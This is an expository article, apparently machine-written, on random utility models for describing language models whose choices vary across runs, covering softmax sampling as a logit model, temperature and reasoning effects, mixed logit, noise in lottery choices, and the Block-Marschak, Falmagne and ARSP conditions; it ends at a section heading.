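# Random utility models for AI agents without fixed preference orderings

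## Fixed preferences, varying choices and the idea of random utility

A random utility model describes mathematically an agent whose choices vary over time. It treats each choice as the best available option under a ranking that the agent draws at random, with the same probabilities every time. Psychologists and economists developed these models for people, who often choose differently when offered the same options again. Researchers now apply them to language models, which do the same. The alternative is to assume that the agent has a single fixed utility function and treat every departure from it as error. Researchers still disagree about whether random utility models are better for describing an artificial agent's preferences, inferring them and aligning them with a person's wishes.

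*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) includes a choice between two portfolios. Portfolio A has an expected return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 per cent; portfolio B has an expected return of 12 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 per cent. The model is told to choose one and reply with A or B only. Suppose a researcher sends this question to a language model a thousand times and gets A in 700 runs and B in 300 (invented figures). What does the model prefer?

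### What a fixed ordering predicts

A menu is the finite set of options offered in one choice, here {A, B}. A choice function assigns to each menu one of its options. A preference ordering is a ranking that is complete, meaning that it compares any two options, and transitive, so that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. A utility function represents the ordering by assigning higher numbers to better options. Every preference ordering of a finite set has many utility functions, because only the order of the numbers matters.

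An agent with a fixed ordering and no ties always chooses the highest-ranked option on the menu. If it chooses an option from a large menu, it must therefore also choose that option from any smaller menu made by removing other options. An observer can test this without knowing the ordering. For example, an agent that chooses A from {A, B, C} ranks A above B, so it must also choose A from {A, B}.

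The test is also sufficient when the record includes a choice for every menu. The ordering starts with the option that the agent chooses from the full set, followed by the option it chooses once the first is removed, and so on until every option is ranked. The highest-ranked member of any menu was therefore chosen from a set that contained the whole menu, so by the test it is also the agent's choice from that menu. Economists call inferring an ordering from choices in this way revealed preference.

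The model in the example chooses A from the menu {A, B} on some runs and B on others, so it has no choice function for the test to examine.

A model's varying choices could be reconciled with a fixed ordering by saying that the model is indifferent between the options. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, considered this reply for human subjects and objected that it would probably make indifference "all-pervasive", because indifference in an ordering is transitive. For example, a model might choose between pairs from a row of ten portfolios, reversing itself between neighbours once in a hundred runs but never picking the tenth over the first. If each rare reversal means that the model is indifferent between two neighbours, then by transitivity it is also indifferent between the first and the tenth, even though it always picks the first.

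The label also hides how often the model makes each choice, so a model that picks A in 51 per cent of runs gets the same label as one that picks it in 99 per cent. Anyone who lets the model choose for them would want to know the difference. Davidson and Marschak kept this information by defining preference in terms of probability. A person absolutely prefers a to b when the probability of choosing a is one, stochastically prefers it when the probability is between a half and one, and is stochastically indifferent only when it is exactly a half. They also inferred strength of preference from frequency. If a person picks a over b more often than c over d, the utility gap between a and b is larger. This is a substantive assumption, and they recognised that it fails when people always make the same choice. People always take six cents over five cents and a large sum over nothing, but nobody thinks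 those two utility gaps are equal.

### Where the variation comes from

Whether the 70 per cent reflects a preference depends on what varied between runs. Davidson and Marschak mention that an experimenter may wrongly treat two options as the same, such as a dollar now and a dollar ten minutes from now. The risk is greater with language models, since a small change in the text can change the answer.

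Some variation arises even when the input stays fixed. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software divides the logits by a number called the temperature, converts the results into probabilities and draws one token. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) stress in *The Token Not Taken* that the computation of the scores is deterministic under controlled conditions and that chance enters at the draw. In their toy example with four candidate tokens, the same logits give the leading token a probability of 0.64 at temperature 1, 0.87 at 0.5 and 0.45 at 2. So a figure like 70 per cent depends on the temperature as well as on the model.

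Sampled reasoning can also make a model's choices vary when the input is fixed. A model that writes out its reasoning first may sample hundreds of tokens before the answer, and each one joins the text from which the model computes the next. By the time the model reaches the final letter, that letter may be nearly certain. The 70 per cent is then how often the reasoning leads to A, rather than the probability of A at the last token. Buchanan and Foster prevent this by requiring a single token as the answer.

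Output can vary even at temperature zero, although the software then takes the highest-scoring token, which should remove chance. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), a study that repeats multiple-choice questions to see whether the answers hold, says only that the output "is, or should be" deterministic at that setting. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) separates randomness that designers intend from randomness in the implementation, which persists at temperature zero. Its causes, according to Hydari and Iqbal, include the mix of requests that a server processes together and low-level numerical routines, both of which can shift the probabilities slightly before any sampling.

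Varying the prompt wording, the order of the options or their labels is different because it changes the input itself. Buchanan and Foster find that moving an option to a different position can alter the value a model attaches to it. If a model picks A in 90 per cent of runs when A comes first and in 50 per cent when it comes second, a researcher who shuffles the order will record 70 per cent, a figure that neither prompt produces by itself.

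Researchers handle the effects of option order in different ways. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, presented each menu to a model 2,000 times and shuffled the items in every query. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, presented every pair in both orders under four wordings, so they could also examine the answers within a single order and wording. Shuffling stops the first position from favouring any particular option, but the resulting choice frequencies depend on the shuffling procedure as well as the model. Lowering the temperature makes a sampled answer more predictable but does not remove its dependence on order.

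### The model, and two uses of its name

A stochastic choice function gives the probability of choosing each option from every menu, instead of a single choice. The example gives one of these probabilities, p(A, {A, B}) = 0.7.

A random utility model explains an agent's choice probabilities with a single probability distribution over preference orderings, which is the same for all menus. The probability of choosing an option from a menu is the total probability of the orderings that rank it above every other option on that menu. Chang and colleagues define the model this way, using strict rankings. The agent can equally draw a utility function instead of a ranking, since each utility function without ties determines a strict ranking.

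Add a third portfolio, C, and let the agent draw from three orderings:

| Ordering, best to worst | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.3 |
| C, A, B | 0.3 |

A ranks above B in the top and bottom rows, so the agent picks A from {A, B} with probability 0.7, as in the example. It also picks B over C with probability 0.7 and C over A with probability 0.6. From the full menu, it picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The more likely choices in the three pairs form a cycle, even though every choice comes from a transitive ordering.

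Many papers use "random utility model" for a much narrower model, in which each option has one fixed score and the agent adds independent noise, drawn from the same distribution for every option, then picks the option with the highest total. This is better called a single-scale model. It is a special case of the broad kind, because each draw of the noise produces a ranking, but it cannot generate the table. Because the noise has the same distribution for every option, an option that wins more than half its comparisons with another must have the higher score. The table would therefore require A's score to exceed B's, B's to exceed C's, and C's to exceed A's, which is impossible.

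The difference between the broad and narrow senses affects how to read published results. Chawla and colleagues define random utility models as latent scores plus independent, identically distributed noise, and report that no such model accounts for the inconsistencies they find in language models. They propose instead that a model first draws one of several lists of scores and then chooses by that list, which is a random utility model in the broad sense. Buchanan and Foster take the random utility model to imply the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the condition that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on the menu. IIA follows from the particular noise distribution they use, not from random utility in general. The choices in the table violate it, since the odds of A against B are 7 to 3 in the pair and 4 to 3 in the full menu.

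*Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) separates models that add independent errors to one utility function from the broader class of models in which the utility function is itself random. When a study rejects "random utility", readers need to know which it tested. Data that rule out the broader class also rule out the independent-error models, but ruling out those models doesn't necessarily rule out the whole class.

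### One agent or many

The same choice probabilities can describe a population or an individual, and Chambers and Echenique (2016) set out both readings in *Stochastic Choice*. In the population reading, many agents each have a stable ordering, and the probability of an option is the share of agents who choose it. A researcher might know how many people bought Italian wine in one shop and French cheese in another without knowing whether they were the same people. In the single-agent reading, one individual chooses at random. Braga, in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, uses a version of the single-agent reading from Loomes and Sugden (1995), in which each person has a set of orderings and draws one separately for each decision.

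Choice frequencies alone cannot separate the two readings, but repeated observation of the same agent can, because a member of the population would give the same answer each time. A language model with fixed weights gives different answers on repeated runs, so the single-agent reading is the natural one. A single agent can still draw its tastes anew for each decision, as in Loomes and Sugden's theory, and the mathematics is the same as for a population. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) is therefore wrong to infer that a model whose parameters vary would suit only a population of different decision-makers, which is its reason for treating the variation as sampling noise and fitting one set of utility parameters.

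Chawla and colleagues give a reason to expect something of this kind. Developers train language models on text by millions of people with incompatible values, and later on feedback from many annotators, so one set of weights may hold something like a population. They add that they are describing only the model's behaviour, not its internal mechanism.

Both readings have a long history. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a law of comparative judgement, in which the perceived strength of a stimulus, such as the heaviness of a weight, fluctuates from one comparison to the next. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived a simple rule for choice probabilities from an axiom about odds. In 1960 H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak found conditions that choice probabilities must meet if they come from a distribution over orderings. The economist Daniel McFadden drew on this work to build models that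 he could estimate from survey data, in which the probabilities came from varied tastes in a population. In Access Magazine he recalled trying them on BART, the rail system then under construction around San Francisco. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 per cent of work trips. His team forecast 6.3 per cent, and the figure in 1975 was 6.2 per cent. He admitted that his team was partly right for the wrong reasons, because it had overestimated how far people would walk to a station.

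### Why the distribution must stay fixed

A random utility model restricts choice data only because it requires the same distribution over preference orderings for every menu. Without that requirement, the model could fit any data, because for each menu we could assign each option's observed frequency to an ordering that ranks that option first. Fitting one menu this way would imply nothing about choices from another.

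If the distribution over orderings is fixed, the choice probabilities for one menu constrain those for another. Every ordering that puts A above both B and C also puts A above B, so the probability of choosing A from {A, B, C} cannot exceed the probability of choosing it from {A, B}. If the model picks A from {A, B} in 70 per cent of runs, it may pick A from {A, B, C} in 40 per cent of runs, but not in 80 per cent. This restriction is the probabilistic counterpart of the test for a fixed ordering, and there are several others like it.

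Buchanan and Foster prove that the rule by which a language model samples a token has an exact random utility representation, with the logits as scores. This is always true within one prompt. But the model computes its logits from the whole prompt, including the menu of options, and nothing in the architecture keeps an option's score the same when another is added. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat the axioms of stable preference as restrictions to test, not as consequences of how the model works.

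## The main models and their relation to softmax sampling

The representation that Buchanan and Foster prove for token sampling is a logit model, one of several random utility models that differ in what varies between choices. Thurstone's is the oldest. Every option a has a score v(a). At each choice the agent adds a normally distributed noise term to every score and picks the option with the highest total. With two options,

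p(a, {a, b}) = Φ((v(a) − v(b)) / s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two noise terms. If an agent picks a in 70 per cent of trials, the two scores lie 0.52 s apart.

Thurstone allowed the noise terms to be correlated and have unequal variances, so his model is single-scale only when they are independent and have equal variance. With three or more options, its choice probabilities are hard to compute because they are integrals with no closed form.

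### The logit formula and where it comes from

The logit model replaces normal noise with Gumbel noise, which has a bell-shaped distribution with a longer right tail. A Gumbel noise term falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). The choice probabilities then have a simple formula. Write w(a) for exp(v(a)), the weight of option a, and W for the sum of the weights on the menu M. Then

p(a, M) = w(a) / W.

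The derivation takes four steps:

1. The total of option a, its score plus its noise, falls below t with probability exp(−w(a)e^(−t)).
2. Differentiating gives the probability density of that total at t, which is w(a)e^(−t) exp(−w(a)e^(−t)).
3. Option a wins with total t if every other total falls below t. The noise terms are independent, so these probabilities multiply and the weights in the exponent add up. The result is w(a)e^(−t) exp(−We^(−t)).
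4. Integrating over all values of t gives w(a)/W.

With two options, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, p(a, {a, b}) = 1 / (1 + exp(v(b) − v(a))), which developers commonly use to fit reward models to human comparisons. It is hard to distinguish from Thurstone's model from pairwise choices alone, because after rescaling, the two curves never differ by more than about one percentage point.

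The formula also extends to full rankings. Under Gumbel noise, which option has the highest total is independent of how high that total is, a property that *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) uses to sample several tokens without replacement. Once a has won, the fact that the other totals fell short of a's therefore carries no information about their order, and they compete for second place by the same rule. This is the Plackett-Luce model:

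p(a first, b second, c third) = w(a) / (w(a) + w(b) + w(c)) × w(b) / (w(b) + w(c)).

Plackett-Luce assumes that the agent builds its ranking from the top down. With weights 4, 2 and 1 for a, b and c, the ranking a, c, b has probability 4/7 × 1/3, or 0.19. An agent that instead removes the worst option first, using the inverse weights, chooses between any two options with the same probabilities but produces that ranking with probability 0.23. So a researcher who fits the model to rankings must know or guess how the agent produced them.

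### Softmax sampling as a logit model

A language model with logits u(i) and temperature τ samples token i with probability

exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ),

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Programmers call this function the softmax. It is the logit formula with scores u(i)/τ. Multiplying all the totals by τ does not change which is highest, so the sampler behaves as if it added Gumbel noise, scaled by τ, to the raw logits and took the largest. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) gives a proof. The temperature is therefore the scale of the noise.

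Suppose tokens A, B and C have logits 2, 1 and 0, and all other tokens have negligible probability. At temperature 1 the weights are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. At temperature 0.5 the logits double before exponentiation, so the weights become 54.60, 7.39 and 1.

| Token | Logit | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
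| B | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| C | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

The logits are the same in both columns, but the standard deviation of the noise falls from 1.28 to 0.64. As a result, the odds of A against B rise from 2.72 to 7.39, which is 2.72 squared.

Some software adds Gumbel noise. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, this suits parallel hardware because it avoids computing running totals over the vocabulary. The textbook method divides a line into segments whose lengths are the token probabilities, then picks the segment where a uniform random number falls. Both methods produce the same probabilities, so nobody could tell from the answers which one the software used. The identity therefore describes the probabilities and does not show whether the network weighs options internally.

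It also applies only to plain softmax sampling. Many systems use nucleus sampling, which discards the least likely tokens before the draw. The discarded tokens then have probability zero, which no logit model with finite scores can produce.

### What the identity does not prove

The derivation does not depend on training, so the identity holds at every prompt for any network that ends in a softmax, even one with random weights. Any list of positive probabilities has this form, because the logarithm of each probability can serve as its score. A perfect fit to the answers at one prompt is therefore not evidence of a preference.

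The identity constrains a language model so little that the model could reproduce the odds of A against B from the previous section's table, which are 7 to 3 in the pair and 4 to 3 in the full menu. A's logit would have to exceed B's by 0.85 when the prompt offers the pair and by 0.29 when it offers the full menu. Each answer would follow the logit formula, but no single list of scores would fit both prompts. The model could even pick A more often from the full menu than from the pair, which no random utility model allows.

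McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, describe a result sometimes called "mother logit", which says that a logit formula can approximate any choice model that is continuous in its arguments, provided that each option's score may depend on everything else on the menu. They note that the approximation need not be consistent with random utility. A language model computes its logits from the whole prompt, so its score for one option can depend on the others listed there.

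The scores count as stable preferences only if they stay the same when the menu changes. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) points out that adding noise and taking the largest total also works on any subset of the options, with the same scores. In the table above, the odds of A against B stay at 2.72 when software blocks token C. But if option C is deleted from the prompt, the network computes new logits for A and B, and only an experiment can show whether they still differ by 1.

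The scores must also not depend on the labels, since a logit belongs to the token "A" and not to the portfolio that the prompt calls A. Suppose a model answers A in 70 per cent of runs and, after the two portfolios swap labels, answers A in 50 per cent. The logit gap in favour of the token A is 0.85 before the swap and zero after it. If the label's advantage simply adds to the portfolio's, each accounts for half of the 0.85. Without the label's advantage, the model would then choose the preferred portfolio in about 60 per cent of runs. Rewording the question can shift the scores in less regular ways, and averaging over the two label assignments would not remove those shifts.

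Buchanan and Foster state that to infer utilities from logits, we must assume that an option's logit equals its utility times a constant κ, plus a term that is the same for every token in the prompt. Subtracting one logit from another cancels the shared term. But κ must be the same in all prompts, because otherwise a larger logit gap might reflect a larger κ instead of a stronger preference. Researchers who see only sampled answers can estimate the ratio κ/τ, but they cannot separate κ from τ unless they know the temperature τ.

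### Answers that follow sampled reasoning

The identity covers one token. When a model reasons before answering, the probability of the answer A is

p(A) = Σ p(r) × p(A after r),

where the sum runs over every possible reasoning text r. The probability of each text is a product of softmax probabilities, one per token, as *Power-SMC* (2026) sets out. The last token still follows the logit formula given the text before it, but the overall answer is an average of many logit models, weighted by how often the model writes each text. An average of this kind is itself a random utility model for that one menu. It need not remain one across menus, because the model writes its reasoning in response to the options, and adding an option can change which texts are likely.

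When a model reasons before answering, temperature also stops being the noise scale of the answer. Suppose a model opens its reasoning with a word about risk in 55 per cent of runs and one about growth in 45 per cent. After "risk" it answers A with probability 0.6, and after "growth" it answers B with probability 0.95. At temperature 1 it answers A in 35 per cent of runs and B in 65 per cent. Lowering the temperature raises the rate of A to 42 per cent at 0.5 and 58 per cent at 0.25, because it makes "risk" more common as the opening word and A more common after it. At temperature zero the model always answers A. If the answer were a single token with the same probabilities at temperature 1, lowering the temperature would favour B instead.

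*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) gives a general proof that lowering the temperature token by token does not sharpen the distribution over whole texts. Sharpening that distribution means raising the probability of each complete text to a power and rescaling once at the end, whereas token temperature rescales at every step. In the invented model, squaring the probabilities of complete texts raises B to 68 per cent, while halving the token temperature lowers it to 58 per cent. Squaring favours "growth" because that opening leads to one very likely text. Changing a reasoning model's temperature may therefore change its majority answer, so researchers cannot treat temperature as a known noise scale when estimating utilities from the model's final answers.

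### The two buses and mixed logit

The main weakness of the logit model, even when its scores are stable, is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the odds between a and b are w(a)/w(b), regardless of the other options. In the standard counterexample, a commuter takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time. A blue bus is then introduced that is identical except for its colour. The commuter is indifferent between the buses, so all three options have the same weight, and the logit model gives each a probability of one third. One would expect the car to keep its 50 per cent and each bus to get 25.

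The error comes from giving the two buses independent noise. A Thurstone model can avoid it by letting their noise terms move together. Mixed logit avoids it by letting the scores themselves vary. Each option has a list of attributes x(a), such as price and travel time. The agent draws a list of weights β for those attributes from a distribution G and then chooses by the logit formula:

p(a, M) = ∫ [exp(β·x(a)) / Σ exp(β·x(b))] dG(β).

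Suppose that on half of all days the commuter favours cars over any bus by 99 to 1, and on the other half favours any bus over cars by 99 to 1. With one bus, the car's probability is the average of 0.99 and 0.01, which is 0.5. With two buses, it is the average of 99/101 and 1/199, which is about 0.49, and each bus gets about 0.25. IIA holds on each kind of day but fails for the averaged probabilities, because the blue bus takes its share mostly from the red bus, on days when the commuter favours buses.

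### How general mixed logit is

The most general random utility model sets no formula for the scores at all. If μ is its fixed distribution over preference orderings, then

p(a, M) = μ(orderings that rank a above everything else in M).

This generality makes the model large. Ten options have 3,628,800 orderings, but a complete record of choices from every menu contains only 4,097 independent probabilities. The model also cannot predict choices of a new option, because it does not use the options' attributes.

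McFadden and Train proved that, under certain conditions, for any random utility model and any margin of error above zero, there is a mixed logit model whose choice probabilities stay within that margin on every menu. The attributes of the options and the observed traits of the agents must stay within bounded, closed ranges. Menus must have a maximum size, and all their options must be distinguishable. Utility must be bounded and change continuously with the attributes, the traits and the random elements, and ties must have probability zero. The distribution of tastes must not depend on the options on offer, which is the condition most in doubt for a language model.

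The theorem guarantees that a good approximation exists but gives no method for finding it. McFadden and Train acknowledge that it does not specify how many terms a researcher needs, and that estimation may fail even when a suitable model exists. Their proof also uses polynomials of the original attributes as new attributes, which many applied studies omit.

*Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026) shows what that omission rules out when the set of options is fixed. If three portfolios have expected returns of 5, 10 and 15 per cent and the score is β times the return, the middle portfolio gets at most a third of the choices from the full menu for any β, so no mixture can describe an agent that usually picks it. Adding a constant to its score can put it first, but then no β makes it clearly the worst. The paper proves that mixed logit can approximate every random utility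 model across menus only if no option's attributes are a weighted average of the others', where the weights add up to one and may be negative. This requires the number of attributes to be at least the number of options minus one. The paper's example uses sales data for four DVDs with two attributes each, which is one attribute too few, so the model cannot approximate half of the possible rankings. A study of ten portfolios that describes each by return and risk alone would be seven attributes short.

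### Noise in choices between lotteries

Lotteries need separate treatment because expected utility theory restricts how an agent may rank them. Gul and Pesendorfer's random expected utility model keeps that restriction in every draw. The agent draws a utility function u for the prizes and picks the lottery with the highest expected utility:

p(ℓ, M) = μ(utility functions u for which E[u(ℓ)] is the highest in M).

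The single-scale alternative computes expected utility from one fixed u and adds independent noise to each lottery's total. The two models differ when, for example, an agent chooses between a certain sum and a larger sum with some probability, and both chances of winning are then cut to a quarter of their original values. If winning nothing has utility zero, both expected utilities also fall to a quarter, so for any given draw of the utility function, an agent with random expected utility makes the same choice before and after the cut. With additive noise, the gap between the lotteries shrinks but the noise does not. A logit agent with a gap of 1 picks the better lottery 73 per cent of the time before the cut and 56 per cent after it. As *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* explains, a researcher could mistake this change for a violation of expected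 utility theory. Additive noise can also make the agent choose a lottery that is worse at every level of winnings, which cannot happen under random expected utility.

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, found a more damaging problem with additive noise. In their example, an agent chooses between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. They use a standard family of utility functions in which m dollars have utility m^(1−ω)/(1−ω), or log m when ω is 1. A higher ω means more risk aversion. Without noise, the agent takes the gamble only if ω is below 0.19. The table applies their two formulas to this example, with the noise at its standard scale.

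| Risk aversion ω | Probability of the gamble, noise added to expected utility | Probability of the gamble, noise added to ω |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.01 |

In the middle column, the probability of gambling falls until ω reaches about 0.75 and then rises. As ω grows, the utilities of both options and the gap between them shrink towards zero while the noise stays the same size, so an extremely risk-averse agent chooses each option about half the time. An agent with ω of 2 and one with ω of about 0.32 both gamble 33 per cent of the time, so choices from this pair alone cannot separate them. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that, for all independent, identically distributed noise, the reversal occurs for every pair of gambles that risk aversion puts in order, unless one gamble is plainly better. The reversal starts at lower levels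 of risk aversion when payoffs are larger.

They fix this by adding the noise to ω, as the right-hand column shows. The agent draws a level of risk aversion and chooses by it without further error, so the probability of gambling always falls as average risk aversion rises. They call this a random parameter model and reserve "random utility" for additive noise, but it is a random utility model in the broad sense, and here also a random expected utility model. Using data from the same 253 experimental subjects, the estimated average ω was 0.66 with additive noise and 0.75 with the random parameter model. Among the most risk-averse subjects, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87.

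Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, reply that the criticism goes too far. They argue that an extremely cautious agent barely distinguishes two lotteries with the same worst outcome, so its choices between them should approach a coin toss. They would require the safe option to become more likely to be chosen as risk aversion rises only where the money value of safety rises too. The example above remains a problem, because a choice between a sure sum and a gamble meets their condition.

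*Risk Aversion Reversals* (Sung and Wincelberg, 2026) shows that another possible defence, that cautious agents have less noise, does not work for the usual utility families. In its example, Anne, the more cautious agent, has an ω of 0.8 and a noise variance of 0.5, while Bob has an ω of 0.3 and a variance of 1. Offered $10 for certain or an even chance of $4 or $16, Anne takes the sure sum 65 per cent of the time and Bob 62 per cent. When every amount is tripled, Bob takes the sure sum more often than Anne, 74 per cent of the time against 69. Letting the noise vary smoothly from menu to menu does not prevent such reversals either.

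Sung and Wincelberg also point to a weakness in the random parameter model. When a gamble has the same average payoff as a sure sum, every risk-averse draw implies choosing the sure sum, so the model predicts no variation. Researchers usually address this by adding a small probability of random error. Sung and Wincelberg prefer to keep additive noise and use utility functions that do not produce reversals.

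Buchanan and Foster take a similar approach with language models, whose sampler already adds Gumbel noise. They define a portfolio's utility as its expected return minus β times its expected squared return, where β measures risk aversion. The difference in utility between two portfolios is then linear in β, so raising β always lowers the probability of choosing the portfolio with the larger expected squared return.

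## The axioms that make random utility testable

Most of the models above assume a formula for the scores or the noise. If one of them fits an agent's choices badly, the formula may be wrong rather than random utility itself. Block and Marschak asked, without assuming a formula, which choice probabilities could come from some distribution over preference orderings.

### Regularity

The simplest restriction is regularity, the condition that adding an option to a menu never raises the probability of choosing an option already on it. In symbols, if menu N contains every option in menu M, then p(a, M) ≥ p(a, N) for every option a in M. The earlier limit on choosing A from {A, B, C} was one example of regularity, and the same reasoning shows that every random utility model obeys it.

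With three options, regularity is also sufficient. The only ordering that ranks a above b but below c is c, a, b, so its probability must be p(a, {a, b}) − p(a, {a, b, c}). Each of the six orderings has a probability of this form, and regularity ensures that none is negative. The probabilities of the two orderings that begin with c sum to the probability of choosing c from the full menu. The same holds for a and b, so the six probabilities sum to one, and they reproduce every choice probability. In the first example of three portfolios, the agent picked A from {A, B} with probability 0.7 and from the full menu with probability 0.4. The difference, 0.3, is the probability of the ordering C, A, B in the table.

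With four options, an agent can obey regularity on every menu and still fit no random utility model. Suppose an agent picks each option half the time from any pair and chooses from larger menus as follows (invented figures):

| Menu | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | – |
| {a, b, d} | 0.4 | 0.3 | – | 0.3 |
| {a, c, d} | 0.4 | – | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| {b, c, d} | – | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
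| {a, b, c, d} | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

No option's probability rises when the menu grows, but no distribution over orderings could produce these choices. If one did, the orderings that rank a above b would have a total probability of 0.5. Adding c to {a, b} lowers a's probability by 0.1, so the orderings that rank c above a and a above b would have a total probability of 0.1. The same is true of d. Orderings that rank a above b but below c or d would therefore have a total probability of at most 0.2, leaving at least 0.3 for orderings that rank a first. But the agent chooses a from the full menu with probability only 0.2.

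### The Block-Marschak inequalities

Block and Marschak turned this bookkeeping into a general formula. For an option a on a menu M, the Block-Marschak polynomial is

K(a, M) = Σ (−1)^k p(a, N),

where the sum runs over every menu N that contains M, and k is the number of options in N that are not in M. For the agent in the table,

K(a, {a, b}) = 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.2 = −0.1.

In a random utility model, K(a, M) is the probability that a beats everything else in M and loses to everything outside it. Saito (2019), in *Lecture Note on the Theory of Random Utility Models*, proves this by inclusion–exclusion. Here the calculation starts with the orderings in which a beats b, then subtracts those in which a also beats c and those in which a also beats d. The orderings in which a beats both c and d have now been subtracted twice, so the calculation adds them back once. The result is the combined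 probability of the orderings c, d, a, b and d, c, a, b, so it cannot be −0.1.

The inequality K(a, {a, b}) ≥ 0 also limits how the effect of adding an option can vary with the menu. *Non-Additive Random Utility Functions* (McClellon, 2015) reports Gul and Pesendorfer's interpretation that adding c to {a, b} must reduce a's probability by at least as much as adding c to {a, b, d} does. This is because a already ranks below d in some of the orderings where it would otherwise lose to c. In the table, however, adding c reduces a's probability by 0.1 when the menu is {a, b} and by 0.2 when it is {a, b, d}. An agent might behave this way if c and d together made a look bad, though neither did so alone.

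McClellon also shows that choice probabilities that obey regularity, even if they violate the other inequalities, always fit a looser model. This model gives weights to sets of orderings but lets a set weigh more than the sum of its parts. In the example, the orderings in which a beats b and c weigh 0.4, and those in which a beats d as well weigh 0.2. If the weights were probabilities, the orderings in which a beats b and c but not d would have to weigh the remaining 0.2, and so would those in which a beats b and d but not c. Together with the orderings in which a beats all three, these two groups would weigh 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 given to all the orderings in which a beats b. The looser model avoids the contradiction by giving the two groups less than 0.2 each. The other inequalities therefore allow us to treat the weights as probabilities.

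### Falmagne's theorem

Block and Marschak proved that if a random utility model generated the choices, none of the polynomials K(a, M) can be negative. In 1978 Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse. Together, these results show that, given choice probabilities for every menu, some random utility model exactly fits them if and only if K(a, M) ≥ 0 for every menu M and every option a in it. According to Saito, the economists Barberá and Pattanaik independently found the same result as Falmagne in 1986.

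Samuel Fiorini published a short proof in 2004 that treats the polynomials as flows through a network. *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (2022) describes the proof as enlightening, and *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) also uses the network representation. The network has a point for every set of options, including the empty set. For each option a in a set M, a line runs from M to the set that remains when a is removed, and it carries a flow of K(a, M).

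A total flow of one leaves the full set. At every set between the full and the empty one, the inflow equals the outflow because the choice probabilities on each menu add up to one. If no line carries a negative amount, the flow splits into routes from the full set to the empty set. Each route removes the options one at a time, which gives an ordering from best to worst, and the flow along the route is that ordering's probability. With four or more options the split may not be unique, so the theorem can establish that a distribution exists without identifying it. No such split exists for the agent in the table, because the line from {a, b} to {b} would have to carry −0.1.

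The number of inequalities grows much more slowly than the number of orderings. Turansick (2025), in *An Alternative Approach for Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, counts 5,120 inequalities for ten options, compared with 3,628,800 orderings. But the theorem requires choice probabilities for all 1,013 menus with at least two of the ten options. At the 2,000 queries per menu that Chang and colleagues used, testing a language model would take about two million queries.

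The axioms for choices between lotteries look simpler. Gul and Pesendorfer characterise random expected utility with four:

- Choices obey regularity.
- Mixing the same lottery into every option, in the same proportion, does not change the choice probabilities.
- Choice probabilities change continuously as one menu is blended into another.
- The agent never chooses a lottery that is an average of others on the menu.

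None of these axioms resembles a Block-Marschak polynomial. McClellon attributes the missing restriction to continuity. Any choice probabilities on a finite set that obey regularity can be extended to lotteries so that the other three axioms hold, even if no random utility model fits the original probabilities.

### The Axiom of Revealed Stochastic Preference

In the 1970s McFadden and Marcel Richter found a condition that applies to whichever menus a researcher happens to have observed. McFadden (2005), in *Revealed stochastic preference*, presents the problem as a population version of revealed preference. Their Axiom of Revealed Stochastic Preference (ARSP) works as follows. Write down any finite list of choices, each consisting of an option and an observed menu that contains it, with repeats allowed. Add up the probabilities of those choices. The total must not exceed the largest number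 of choices on the list that any one preference ordering would make. In symbols,

p(a₁, M₁) + … + p(aₙ, Mₙ) ≤ max over orderings R of [the number of i for which R ranks aᵢ highest in Mᵢ].

Border (2007), in *Introductory notes on stochastic rationality*, gives a short argument that every random utility model satisfies the axiom. The left-hand side is the expected number of listed choices that the agent makes if it draws an ordering for each. This is an average over orderings, so it cannot exceed the maximum.

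The agent in the table violates ARSP, as six choices show: b from {a, b}, a from {a, b, c}, a from {a, b, d}, and each of b, c and d from the full menu. Their probabilities add up to 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 2.1. An ordering that ranks a first in both three-option menus must rank a first overall, so it yields none of the other listed choices. An ordering that ranks a first in only one of those menus still ranks a above b, which rules out b from {a, b}, so it can add only one choice from the full menu. All other orderings also yield at most two of the listed choices. The sum can therefore be at most 2 under random utility, and the agent exceeds this limit by 0.1, the same amount by which its Block-Marschak polynomial fell below zero.

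Border also shows that when an agent's choices never vary, ARSP rules out exactly the cycles that the ordinary theory of revealed preference rules out. If the agent always picks a over b, b over c and c over a, the probabilities of those three choices add up to 3, but no ordering is consistent with more than two of them, so the agent violates ARSP.

### Stoye's proof
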